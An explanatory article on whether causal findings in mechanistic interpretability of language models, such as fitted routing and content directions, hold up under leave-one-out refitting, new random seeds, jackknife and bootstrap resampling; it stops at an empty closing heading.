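# Testing whether causal interpretability findings survive refitting and new random seeds

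## What is fitted when researchers test whether part of a model causes a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Many of its findings are causal claims about part of a language model, for example that the part makes the model refuse a harmful request or carries the fact the model is about to state. That part is called the component. It may be a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers, an attention head, or something larger such as a circuit or a learned feature. Researchers usually estimate the component from examples, often only a handful, by a procedure that may involve random choices. Different examples or random choices would have given a somewhat different component and perhaps a different finding. Researchers can check how much the results change by refitting with some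 examples left out and by repeating the procedure with new random seeds.

### Activations, layers and heads

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack as a channel, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream at a given token is the sum of that token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

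Each layer has two blocks. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from the stream at one token into the stream at another. The feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. In the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave out a rescaling step and write the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before it, the attention block's output and the feed-forward block's output. All these intermediate values are activations. They change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

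A vector with three thousand entries is a point in a space of three thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers who treat a concept as a direction assume that moving the activations along one particular arrow strengthens the concept, whatever else the text is about. Zhang and colleagues list this as the premise behind all methods that steer a model by adding vectors. It is a working assumption, and finding an arrow doesn't confirm it, because the arithmetic below returns one for any two groups of prompts, even if the model doesn't represent any difference between them as a direction.

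### Fitting a direction from pairs of prompts

In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) ask a model which continent Kenya is in, then ask the same question about China. They record the residual stream at the last token of each input and subtract one vector from the other. A fitting pair is two contrasting inputs used in this way.

The difference contains what the researcher is after, namely the change of requested country, and a good deal besides. As Wei and colleagues point out, the two prompts also differ in the country's name and in how the model cuts that name into tokens. One common remedy is to average over several pairs that share the same contrast. For pair i, let hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ be the activations on its two prompts and let dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. The fitted direction is

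v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.

The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so researchers call this method difference in means. Suppose each dᵢ is a shared part c plus noise eᵢ specific to that pair. Then v is c plus the average of the noise. If the noise is unrelated from pair to pair, it partly cancels, and the typical length of its average shrinks with the square root of n. That length is a tenth of the single-pair value with 100 pairs, but almost 60 per cent of it with three.

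The number of pairs used to fit a vector varies a lot. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts Activation Addition, which takes its vector from one pair, with Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many. Wei and colleagues use few pairs. For one of their directions, they give the model two invented records (Kenya has marker "dax", China has marker "fep") and ask for the marker in the first record or in the second. They do this with three pairs of records, then subtract the average of the three "second" vectors from the average of the three "first" vectors. Each pair therefore supplies a third of the result, and a leave-one-out fit would use only two pairs.

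A fit is one estimate of a component from one set of examples, and it often involves more than taking a single average. For their single-country questions, Wei and colleagues start with the difference between two countries' activations in one wording. They subtract the part that lies in a two-dimensional space they associate with continents, then the part along the first-versus-second direction, and rescale the remainder to length one. They estimated the continent space from just six countries, and using different ones would change the final direction even if the Kenya and China prompts stayed the same.

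### Changing the activations and scoring the result

On its own, a fitted direction describes a difference between prompts. To test whether it affects the output, researchers intervene by changing the activations partway through a run and letting the remaining layers compute from the changed values.

The simplest intervention is to add the direction, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use α = 0.8 about three quarters of the way through the layers of each of four models. The scale of the residual stream varies with depth and between models, so the same α can be a large push in one place and a small one in another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also expresses the push relative to the typical size of the activations at the chosen layer.

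Removal sets the coordinate of the model's state h along v to zero. If v has length one, this coordinate is the dot product of v with h − b, where b is a reference point, and removal subtracts the coordinate times v from h. Wei and colleagues put b halfway between the Kenya and China activations, so that after removal the state favours neither country along v. They also test reversal, which subtracts twice the coordinate times v and so moves the state to the other country's side.

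Swapping, or activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeat an argument for swapping, which is that the component only takes values that some real input would have produced. Swapping the entire vector at a token requires no fitting, but it moves everything the vector holds. Researchers must fit a direction before they can swap only the part of the vector that lies along it.

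Scores usually compare two answers. For the Kenya question, Wei and colleagues subtract the log-probability of "Asia" from the log-probability of "Africa". If an answer has more than one token, they average over its tokens. The causal effect of the intervention is the change in this gap. With natural logarithms and one-token answers, a drop of 2.4 in the gap means the ratio of the probability of "Africa" to that of "Asia" has fallen by a factor of about eleven.

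Any large enough intervention will disturb a model, so the loss of margin must be compared with the loss under a control intervention that should lack the claimed effect. Wei and colleagues draw eight random vectors with the same length as the real change, and subtract the largest of the eight average losses from the average loss under the real intervention. At layer 32 of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 36 layers, the correct answer loses 2.418 units of margin under removal and 7.200 under reversal after this subtraction. The model still prefers the right continent on all 96 questions after removal, and it changes its preference on only 15 after reversal. Swapping the whole vector changes its preference on all 96. Counting only switched answers would therefore have shown no effect of removal.

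The score also has to compare the right pair of answers. Gao and colleagues fitted a direction on multiple-choice questions about social behaviour in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then reassigned the letters without refitting the direction. In one reassignment, the intervention still moved the gap between the *old letters* by 3.07 the way it had been fitted to, but it moved the gap between the intended *labels* by 0.97 the wrong way. The two scores are the same with the original letters, and the direction had looked successful on both.

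### Separate examples for fitting, choosing and evaluating

After fitting, researchers usually have to choose where to intervene. Qwen, for example, has 36 layers, each with its own fitted direction. If a researcher measures the effect at all 36 and reports the largest, that effect is the largest partly by luck. A direction also tends to separate the examples it was fitted on, partly because it picks up accidental differences between them.

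The standard precaution is to use three sets of examples. Researchers find the direction on a fitting set, choose the layer (and the strength, if it isn't already fixed) on a validation set, and measure the reported effect on an evaluation set. They should not look at the evaluation set until the other choices are final. Wei and colleagues fit the continent space on six countries and choose the layers using three further pairs of countries. They then measure the effect on 24 new pairs, each in two wordings not used in the fit. Gao and colleagues also settle the direction, layer and strength before any test, and they keep each group of related items together so that near-copies are not split between sets.

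Papers name their data sets differently, which can mislead readers. Wei and colleagues call their last set "validation", while Mueller and colleagues use that name for the middle set and call the last one "test". Some studies also divide the evaluation examples into separate partitions and measure the effect in each. For their two-country questions, Wei and colleagues use two partitions of three country pairs each.

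The data used for fitting and evaluation can also be only partly separate. For the single-country questions, the direction used on an evaluation pair comes from that same pair's activations in the first wording. The pair was not used to choose the layer, and the other two wordings were not used to compute the direction. The result is therefore evidence that the direction transfers across wordings, but weaker evidence that one direction would work for countries whose activations the researchers had never recorded.

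### What an interval over evaluation examples covers

Let E(f) be the average effect, over all prompts of the relevant kind, of an intervention that uses the fit f. An experiment with one fit estimates E(f) for that f. Whether this is the right quantity to estimate depends on the claim. In a position paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. An engineer who plans to install one particular vector in a product needs only E(f) for that vector. Someone who claims that the *model* uses a certain direction to keep track of the requested country needs more than E(f) for one fit, because the claim isn't about the three or six examples used to produce f. If E(f) is large for one reasonable choice of examples and near zero for another, the claim is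 doubtful.

Elementary probability shows where the uncertainty sits. Write Ê for the effect measured on a finite evaluation set. If both the fit and the evaluation examples could have come out differently, and independently of each other, then

variance of Ê = (average over fits of the variance of Ê given f) + (variance over fits of E(f)).

Researchers usually compute the confidence interval with a bootstrap, in which they redraw the evaluation examples many times, with replacement, and recompute the average each time. This estimates the variance given one f, but not the second term, the variance across different f. Adding evaluation examples narrows the interval without reducing the second term. Gao and colleagues report an effect of 4.63 with an interval from 4.59 to 4.67, which they obtained by resampling groups of evaluation items while keeping their directions fixed. The narrow interval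 shows that they measured the effect of those directions precisely, but not how much the effect would change with directions fitted on other training pairs.

Results can therefore vary with the fitting examples as well as the evaluation examples. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make a related point about components in general: a component's measured importance depends on which inputs the researcher samples and how they alter them, so it is not a fixed property of the component.

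Random choices in the procedure can also affect the result. For example, Wei and colleagues calculate an effect by subtracting the largest result from eight random control vectors, and drawing more vectors can only raise that maximum or leave it unchanged. They repeated the calculation with sixteen vectors. When they measured how interventions at layer 32 alter the continent information at layer 36, the interval for removal included zero with both eight and sixteen controls, while the interval for reversal stayed above zero.

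Researchers usually control these choices with a random seed, but what the seed changes varies between studies. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), each of five seeds gives different fitting prompts and control directions but the same evaluation prompts, so the paper's "seed variability" includes variation from the fitting prompts.

Rerunning with new seeds does not make up for a small evaluation set. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, reports that the spread of one model's scores over three seeds was less than half a point on a hundred-point scale for each of the five tasks tried. It warns against using that spread as a confidence interval, because every run answered the same items and the choice of items is the larger source of uncertainty.

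Results can also vary with the model studied. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* tests whether tools built on one model work on another, which gives many source-and-target pairs from a limited number of models. Resampling the models gave intervals two to three times as wide as resampling the pairs, because pairs that share a model are not independent. A study of one model cannot estimate this variation, however many prompts it uses.

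*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies variance across seeds and datasets as estimation error. It distinguishes this from cases where several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, a problem that more careful sampling would not fix.

An interval over evaluation examples covers variation in those examples and in whatever the researcher recomputes along with them. Usually researchers recompute nothing else, but the single-country experiment of Wei and colleagues is a partial exception. They resampled the 24 country pairs, keeping each pair's four questions together, and got an interval for removal of 1.721 to 2.976. Each pair has its own direction, so the interval includes some variation between directions. But every resample uses the same six countries for the continent space, the same three pairs of records for the direction they subtract, the same layer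 (32), and the same model (Qwen).

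## How does a test across leave-one-out fits and seeds work?

In a second experiment, which uses questions that name two countries, Wei and colleagues refit their components without some of the countries used for fitting. They test each fit with three random seeds on two partitions and require three of the four fits to pass.

### The claim about routing and content

A prompt in this experiment lists Kenya as the first country and China as the second, and ends with a question about which continent the first country is in. Changing "first" to "second" in the question changes the right answer from Africa to Asia. The prompt doesn't include either country's continent, so that information has to come from the model's weights.

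Wei and colleagues argue that the residual stream at the last token of such a prompt contains two components that affect the answer at different depths. *Routing* specifies which fact the question requests, here the continent of the first country or of the second. *Content* is the fact itself, such as Africa. They claim that the answer depends on routing at certain layers but much less at later ones, where it still depends on content. They call this change a routing–content handoff.

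They look for it in three small open models, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct (36 layers), Gemma-3-4B-Instruct (34 layers) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers). In Qwen they compare layers 29 and 31 with layers 32 and 34, so even the earlier layers are most of the way through the model. In Gemma they compare layer 24 with layers 25 and 30, and in Llama they compare layers 15 and 24 with layer 28.

### Fitting and deleting the two components

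The data are 24 countries, split into four groups of six. Each group forms three pairs of countries from different continents, and each pair gives two questions, one for each request. The first group supplies the six fitting questions, and the second helps to screen layers. The last two are the partitions, validation A and validation B.

To fit the content component, Wei and colleagues average the activations on the two fitting questions whose answer is Africa, and do the same for Asia and Europe. They then subtract the overall average from each of the three. The resulting vectors sum to zero, so they lie in a plane, which is the content component. To delete content, they subtract the part of the model's state that lies in that plane, measured from the overall average.

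Routing is a single direction that they use for every country pair, unlike in the single-country experiment. To compute it, they average the activations on the three first-country questions and subtract the average for the three second-country questions. As in the single-country experiment, they then remove the parts that lie in the content plane and along the "dax" and "fep" direction, and rescale the remainder to length one. To delete routing, they move the state's coordinate along this direction to the midpoint between the two averages.

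The effect is again the margin lost when routing is deleted minus the margin lost under the strongest of eight random controls. At layer 31 of Qwen, deleting routing lowers the correct answer's margin by 0.80 and the strongest random control lowers it by 0.25, so the effect is 0.55. At layer 32 the two losses are 0.01 and 0.42, so the effect is −0.41. A negative effect means the deletion did less damage than the strongest random control. Here the deletion did almost no damage, although it moved the state slightly further than at layer 31. Gemma shows a similar drop, from 1.96 (3.21 minus 1.25) at layer 24 to −0.46 (0.23 minus 0.69) at layer 25.

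### Four fits, three seeds and two partitions

The first of the four fits uses all three fitting pairs. Each of the other three omits one pair, which leaves four questions.

For each fit, Wei and colleagues delete the component at one layer and measure the effect with each of three seeds on each of the two partitions. That makes six cells per fit, and 24 cells for each component at each layer. Write E(f, s, p) for the effect with fit f, seed s and partition p. Then

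fit f passes if the smallest of its six values E(f, s, p) is above zero,

and the component meets the pass criterion at that layer if at least three of the four fits pass. The size of a positive effect makes no difference. To take invented numbers, a fit with effects of 0.02 in all six cells passes, while a fit with five effects of 2 and one of −0.01 fails. Whether three of four is a sensible threshold is a separate matter.

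Leaving out a pair also unbalances the design. With all three pairs, each continent appears once as the first country and once as the second, so differences between continents cancel when the researchers subtract second-country from first-country questions. Suppose the pairs are Africa–Asia, Asia–Europe and Europe–Africa, and a fit omits the last. Africa now appears only first and Europe only second, so half of the difference between them enters the routing direction. Removing the content plane should take most of it out if that plane still comes from all six questions. If the researchers refit the plane on the remaining four, its Africa average comes only from a first-country question and its Europe average only from a second-country question. The plane then contains some routing, so removing it removes some routing too. Wei and colleagues don't state which they did. A leave-one-out fit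 could therefore fail because of the lost balance, even if no pair is unusual.

Wei and colleagues describe the comparison layers as summaries of regions selected from the original evidence. In their first analysis of continent-name answers, they call an effect stable if it is positive in the screening group and in both partitions. Routing was stable at layers 27–29 and 31 in Qwen, at 17 and 19–24 in Gemma, and at 15, 21 and 24 in Llama. These lists include all the earlier comparison layers and none of the later ones. The researchers don't explain why they kept layers 29 and 31 in Qwen and dropped 27 and 28. The refitting test uses the same two partitions, where the fit on all three pairs had already given a positive effect at every earlier comparison layer, so most of the new information comes from the three leave-one-out fits.

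### What the seeds vary and when the criterion was fixed

Wei and colleagues don't state what the three seeds change, but most likely each seed draws a new set of eight random control vectors. They mention seeds only once more, when describing how they generate these vectors. The fits are averages and projections, which come out the same every time. When they reloaded the models and repeated their main runs, all the recorded scores agreed exactly, so nothing else in those runs seems to vary by chance.

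On that reading, the real deletion does the same damage under all three seeds, and only the amount subtracted from it changes. The six cells of a fit therefore contain two measurements of the deletion, one per partition. The fit passes if both exceed the largest of 24 control averages, eight per seed. Using three seeds makes the comparison with random changes stricter than using one, but it adds no information about how the component varies with the fitting examples.

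In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) uses three seeds to test whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a misleading hint in the prompt. He explains that the fitted direction is the same under all three seeds, and that the seed changes only the two comparison directions, one fitted to scrambled labels and one drawn at random.

It is also unclear when Wei and colleagues set the criterion. They call it "registered" but give no date, registry or link. In psychology the word has a fairly definite meaning. Under the journal guidance in Psychological Science's *Preregistration of Research Plans*, researchers post their plans in a locked, time-stamped file in an online repository, preferably before they collect data and at the latest before they analyse them. The guide *Preregistration* distinguishes a registration, which is an entry in a public registry, from a protocol,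 which is a detailed plan. Wei and colleagues may mean a protocol they kept themselves. They publish hashes (digital fingerprints) of their files, which let readers check that a file hasn't changed since its hash was computed but don't show when the rule was written. Eftekharizadeh, by contrast, says he wrote his decision rules into the protocol before he opened the test data. The word "registered" is the only evidence that the three-of-four rule came before the results.

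### Results for the three models

The table gives the number of fits that pass in each comparison.

| Model | Component | Layers | Fits that pass | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Routing, earlier | 29 and 31 | 3/4 | Yes |
| Qwen | Routing, later | 32 and 34 | 0/4 | No |
| Qwen | Content | every listed layer | 4/4 | Yes |
| Gemma | Routing, earlier | 24 | 4/4 | Yes |
| Gemma | Routing, later | 25 and 30 | 0/4 | No |
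| Gemma | Content | every listed layer | 4/4 | Yes |
| Llama | Routing, earlier | 15 and 24 | 2/4 | No |
| Llama | Routing, later | 28 | not reported | – |
| Llama | Content | every listed layer | 4/4 | Yes |

Wei and colleagues number only the earlier layers when they report these counts. The later numbers in the table are from their main comparison.

For Qwen and Gemma, routing meets the criterion at the earlier layers and fails at the later ones, while content passes throughout, as the handoff claim predicts. For Llama, the test supports only the content part of the claim.

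The counts are coarse because a single cell without a positive effect fails the whole fit. A result of 3/4 means that between 18 and 23 of the 24 cells were positive. A result of 2/4 means between 12 and 22 were, so Llama could have had more positive cells than Qwen. Even 0/4 could mean 20 positive cells, if each fit failed in just one. The zeros for later routing are therefore weak evidence on their own that the effect has gone, and the raw losses at layers 31 and 32 of Qwen show the drop more directly. Wei and colleagues don't report the 24 individual effects or which fits failed, so a reader can't tell whether the same fit failed at both Qwen layers, or whether Llama's two failures include the fit on all three pairs.

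### The evaluation on 24 new country pairs

Wei and colleagues also test the components on 48 countries they had not used before, in 24 pairs. Combining two country orders, two wordings and two requests gives eight questions per pair, or 192 in total. Without an intervention, all three models prefer the correct answer on every question. The components come from the original six fitting questions, and the researchers chose the layers before testing the new countries.

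They average the losses within each pair and over the layers in each set, then average over pairs and subtract the strongest control. To compute the intervals, they resample the 24 pairs 2,000 times and find the strongest control again each time. The table shows the effects, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Effect on the answer margin | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier routing | 0.515 (0.403 to 0.577) | 3.280 (2.853 to 3.681) | 0.102 (0.075 to 0.120) |
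| Later routing | −0.155 (−0.215 to −0.113) | −0.148 (−0.299 to −0.057) | −0.010 (−0.036 to 0.010) |
| Earlier minus later routing | 0.669 (0.560 to 0.758) | 3.428 (3.031 to 3.846) | 0.112 (0.075 to 0.144) |
| Later content | 6.035 (5.583 to 6.438) | 13.270 (12.365 to 13.889) | 8.281 (8.053 to 8.453) |

In all three models, deleting routing has a larger effect at the earlier layers than at the later ones. At the later layers, deleting content has a much larger effect than deleting routing. In Llama, the effect of deleting routing at the earlier layers is clearly above zero here, although only two of its four fits passed.

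The two results are compatible because the new-country evaluation varies the countries, while the refitting test varies the fitting pairs. The new-country evaluation tests whether one fit's effect holds for countries the researchers hadn't tried, which concerns the first term of the variance formula given earlier. The refitting test keeps the evaluation countries fixed and checks whether other fitting pairs would also have given a positive effect, which concerns the second term.

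Llama's results have at least two possible explanations. The direction may depend heavily on which pairs go into the fit, so that the full fit works and some of the others don't. Or all four directions may have a small real effect, which the strongest random control sometimes exceeds when a partition has only six questions. The second explanation is plausible because Llama's earlier routing effect is about 0.1 on the new pairs, compared with 8.3 for content at the later layer. The pass counts can't distinguish between the two explanations, but testing all four fits on the 24 new pairs would help, because it would reduce the noise in each cell while still varying the fitting examples.

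For Qwen, Wei and colleagues do combine new fits with the new pairs, but they change the labels and keep all six fitting questions. There are ten ways to split six questions into two groups of three, and only one puts the first-country questions together. They fit a direction to each of the nine wrong splits and compare its damage with the true direction's. The true direction does more damage than the strongest wrong one over layers 29 and 31 together and at layer 31 alone, but at layer 29 the interval for the difference includes zero. Layer 29 had passed the refitting test with three of four fits, so passing that test doesn't guarantee a clear advantage over a direction fitted to the wrong labels.

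All four fits share the same fitting recipe, and another Qwen experiment on the same pairs shows how much depends on it. Wei and colleagues build a separate routing direction for each pair instead of one direction for all countries. Averaged over layers 32 to 36, deleting the pair's own direction has an effect of 3.092, while deleting the shared direction from the same reference point has an effect of −0.195. The pair-specific deletion also moves the state about five times as far, so they can't tell whether the difference in effect comes from the direction or the distance. Either way, the decline applies to the shared direction and can't be extended to everything the model represents about the request.

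### The procedure as a general algorithm

The same test works for any component that researchers estimate from separable groups of examples. Let n be the number of fitting groups, S the number of seeds, P the number of partitions and k the number of fits that must pass. Wei and colleagues use n = 3, S = 3, P = 2 and k = 3.

1. Write down the component, the intervention, the effect measure, the direction of effect the claim predicts, and the controls.
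2. Set aside P partitions that share no examples with the fitting groups. Use other examples to choose the layer and the strength of the intervention.
3. Choose S and k, and state what a new seed changes. Save all these decisions in a dated file before measuring any effect on the partitions.
4. Fit the component once on all n groups, then n more times with a different group left out each time. Repeat every step that uses the fitting examples, including any subtraction of other components, or state which steps stay fixed.
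5. For each of the n + 1 fits, each seed and each partition, intervene on the model and measure the average change in the output. Subtract the result for the strongest control. This gives (n + 1) × S × P cells.
6. Pass a fit if the effect has the predicted sign in all of its S × P cells.
7. Pass the component if at least k fits pass.
8. Publish the effect in every cell and identify the omitted group for each fit, whether or not the component passes.

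## What does leaving out one fitting example reveal?

When a component is an average over fitting pairs, a researcher can calculate exactly how far it will move if one pair is left out. This shows which pairs a finding depends on. The test is demanding with three pairs, but passing it with a hundred shows almost nothing, because leaving out one pair then barely changes the average.

### How one pair moves an average

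Let v be the average of n differences d₁ to dₙ. Without pair i, the remaining differences add up to nv − dᵢ, so the leave-one-out fit is

v₋ᵢ = (nv − dᵢ) / (n − 1) = v + (v − dᵢ) / (n − 1).

Leaving out one pair moves the fit away from that pair. With three pairs, the fit moves by half of the omitted pair's difference from the average, and with a hundred pairs it moves by 1/99 of that difference.

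The jackknife turns these movements into a standard error. Maurice Quenouille, a British statistician, began recomputing estimates without part of the data around 1949 in order to reduce bias. In 1958 John Tukey proposed using the spread of the recomputed values to measure uncertainty, and he named the method after the pocket knife. Let E₋ᵢ be the effect of the fit without pair i, and Ē the average of these n effects. Then

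jackknife standard error = √[ (n − 1)/n × sum of (E₋ᵢ − Ē)² ].

An ordinary variance divides the sum of squares by n − 1. The jackknife multiplies that sum by almost one, because leave-one-out fits share most of their data and so differ little. If the effect is an average over pairs, the formula gives the textbook standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n. It also works for many other effects, as long as a small change in the data makes a small change in the result. It is unreliable if the procedure picks the best layer anew for each fit, because omitting one pair can change which layer is picked.

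### An example with three pairs

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the three pair differences are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 2). Let the effect of a direction be its dot product with (1, −0.6), so that the first coordinate raises the score and the second lowers it. The table's last column gives the cosine similarity with the full fit. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

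| Fit | Direction | Effect | Cosine with the full fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Without pair 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.4 | 0.89 |
| Without pair 2 | (0.5, 1) | −0.1 | 0.95 |
| Without pair 3 | (2, 0.5) | 1.7 | 0.86 |

Two of the four fits have a positive effect. The leave-one-out effects average 0.4 and lie 0.8 below, 0.5 below and 1.3 above that average. To get the standard error, we add the squares of these differences (2.58), take two thirds of the sum (1.72), and take the square root. The result is about 1.3, about three times the effect. With only three pairs, a 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from about −5.2 to 6.0.

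The fit with the highest effect omits pair 3, the only pair with a negative effect. On their own, the three differences have effects of 2, 1.4 and −2.2. A researcher who called pair 3 an outlier and dropped it would report an effect of 1.7 with a standard error of 0.3, which looks like a solid finding. An unusually high leave-one-out effect is a reason to examine the omitted pair rather than to prefer the fit. Dropping the pair is defensible if the researcher can point to a fault that doesn't depend on the effect, such as a mislabelled prompt.

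### Why the number of pairs matters so much

In the example, the fit without pair i turns negative when eᵢ, the effect of pair i's own difference, is larger than the sum of all the pair effects. That sum is 1.2, so omitting either pair 1 or pair 2 makes the fit negative. With a hundred pairs, a single omission reverses the sign only if the effects of the other 99 add up to less than zero, which hardly ever happens, even when the evidence is poor.

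If the full effect is positive and leaving out one pair brings it to zero or below, the jackknife standard error must be at least as large as the full effect. An effect more than one standard error above zero therefore keeps its sign in every leave-one-out fit, whatever the number of pairs. Below one standard error, the number of pairs matters. With three pairs, an effect smaller than half its standard error always changes sign in at least one fit. With a hundred pairs whose effects follow a normal curve, the sign usually survives until the effect is down to about a quarter of its standard error. These results are exact only when the effect is linear in the direction, but they show roughly how strict the sign test is.

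They also show that agreement among several fits proves little. Suppose the component has no real effect and the pair effects are independent normal noise around zero. With three pairs, the full fit and all three leave-one-out fits are positive a quarter of the time, whereas four fits from separate data would all be positive one time in sixteen. With a hundred pairs, all 101 fits are positive about two times in five, close to the one half for the full fit alone. The fits agree this often because they share data. With n pairs, any two leave-one-out effects have a correlation of (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three pairs and 0.99 for a hundred, so they don't count as independent replications.

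A researcher with a hundred pairs can learn more from the hundred values of eᵢ than from the leave-one-out effects. If the effect is linear in the direction, the leave-one-out effects contain the same information, but their range is 99 times narrower.

### Omitting a template, topic or dataset

Fitting pairs often fall into groups of similar pairs. If a hundred pairs use five sentence templates, 20 pairs each, then omitting one pair leaves 19 others with the same template, so leave-one-out fits cannot show what depends on the wording.

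To see how much this hides, suppose each pair's effect is the sum of a common part, a part specific to its template with variance g², and a part of its own with variance s². With G templates of m pairs each,

variance of the average effect = g²/G + s²/(Gm).

Omitting single pairs treats all Gm pairs as independent and estimates the variance as roughly (g² + s²)/(Gm). With five templates of 20 pairs and both variances equal to one, this gives a standard error of about 0.13 when the true value is about 0.46. Omitting whole templates corrects this. If a template has m of the n pairs and its own average is d̄, the fit without it is v + m(v − d̄)/(n − m). Each omission now removes a fifth of the data, so the test is somewhat informative again, although a standard error computed from five templates is rough.

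Which group of examples to omit depends on what the researcher wants to claim. To test whether a direction works for new wordings, the researcher should omit templates, and to test whether it works for new subjects, the researcher should omit topics. A researcher who worries that the direction reflects the writing style of one benchmark should omit datasets. The questions Wei and colleagues used for fitting all share one template, so omitting a pair of countries could not test whether the result depends on the wording.

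Some groups of examples are easy to overlook, such as recordings of the same speaker. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares directions for different emotions in a speech model, built from recordings of ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions came from the speakers' voices, which was detectable only because the data were split by speaker. Among written prompts, texts produced by the same language model can form a similar group. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that their concept directions depended on which language model had written the contrasting texts, and that this dependence was larger than the alignments they were trying to measure. If one model writes all the fitting pairs, leaving out any one pair doesn't remove that model's influence.

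### Disjoint halves, the bootstrap and small subsets

Fitting one direction on half of the pairs and another on the rest gives two fits with no examples in common. If the pairs are independent, the fits are too, so their agreement counts as a replication, unlike agreement between leave-one-out fits. However, each fit uses only half the data. Repeating the split many times makes the result depend less on any one split but adds no new data.

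Researchers can also bootstrap the fitting pairs and refit the component on each redrawn set. This changes the fit much more than omitting one pair does, and it gives a distribution of effects. The bootstrap works poorly with three pairs, because they allow only ten different combinations and one draw in nine repeats the same pair three times. As with the jackknife, if the pairs come in groups, researchers should redraw whole groups.

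Both methods describe typical variation. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the worst case, a small set of observations whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Trying every set is impractical, so they use a derivative to approximate each observation's influence on the result, remove the most influential observations together, and refit to check. They overturned the conclusions of several published economics papers by removing less than one per cent of the data.

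For an effect that is linear in an averaged direction, the search is easy, because the pairs to remove are those with the largest eᵢ. If a hundred pairs have normally distributed effects with a mean two standard errors above zero, no single omission can change the sign, but removing the eleven or so most favourable pairs does. The result therefore depends on a minority of the pairs, which a researcher can read to find out what they have in common. The reversal doesn't show that the effect is false, since the search chose those pairs to produce it. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would shrink the standard error, but the share that must be removed to reverse the sign would stay at about a tenth.

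In a real network the effect isn't linear, so the ranking is only approximate and the researcher must confirm it with an actual intervention. For averaged directions, refitting takes almost no computing time once the activations are stored. Most of the time goes into running the model on the evaluation examples.

### A stable direction and a stable effect

Many studies refit a direction and report only its cosine with the original, which can hide a change in its effect. In the three-pair example, the fit without pair 2 has a cosine of 0.95 with the full fit, but its effect is −0.1 instead of 0.4. The full direction is almost perpendicular to the one that matters for the score, so a small rotation changes the sign of the effect.

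Conversely, a refit can reverse a direction without changing the effect of removing it. Removal, unlike addition, has the same result for v and −v, so if a refit returned −v with the same reference point, its cosine with the original would be −1 but its removal effect would be identical.

To interpret a cosine, the reader also needs to know what value pure noise would give. In a space of thousands of dimensions, unrelated differences are nearly perpendicular, so fits to disjoint halves of pure noise have a cosine near zero. A leave-one-out fit, however, shares its data with the full fit. If the differences from n pairs are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between the two fits is √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.82 with three pairs and 0.995 with a hundred. A bootstrap fit to a hundred such differences has a cosine of about 0.71 with the full fit. With a hundred pairs, a leave-one-out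 cosine of 0.99 is therefore almost no evidence that the direction is reproducible, while the same cosine between disjoint halves would be strong evidence.

A refitted direction may still be just as close to another concept's direction as to its original. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* fits emotion directions on two disjoint halves of the speakers and compares them. The "angry" direction from one half has a cosine of 0.65 with "angry" from the other half and 0.60 with "surprise". For "sad", the cosine between the two halves is 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion. When the researchers steered the model with these directions, only emotions with a clear gap reached their own target.

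A direction can be reproducible because of a confound in the data. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) fits directions for chemical properties inside a model of molecules and refits them on 100 bootstrap samples. For nearly all the properties, the median cosine similarity between the refitted and original directions is close to 1. The paper warns that this doesn't rule out confounds, since a confound present throughout the data will appear in every resample.

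In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors fitted on different datasets have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 in Qwen-3.5 9B, yet steering has no effect on the model's behaviour. In Gemma-3 12B, where steering works, three of the four vectors have pairwise similarities of 0.72 to 0.91, and the fourth aligns with none of them. The paper concludes that moderate alignment alone doesn't predict whether steering will succeed.

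*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards a chosen language, scores the stability of its fitted subspace and of its output separately, then reports a weighted average of the two. A high value for one can therefore hide a low value for the other. The subspace score comes from refitting on resampled data and the output score from resampling the evaluation prompts, so neither measures how the output would change under the refitted subspaces, which a test of a causal finding needs to measure.

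### What happens when researchers refit steering vectors

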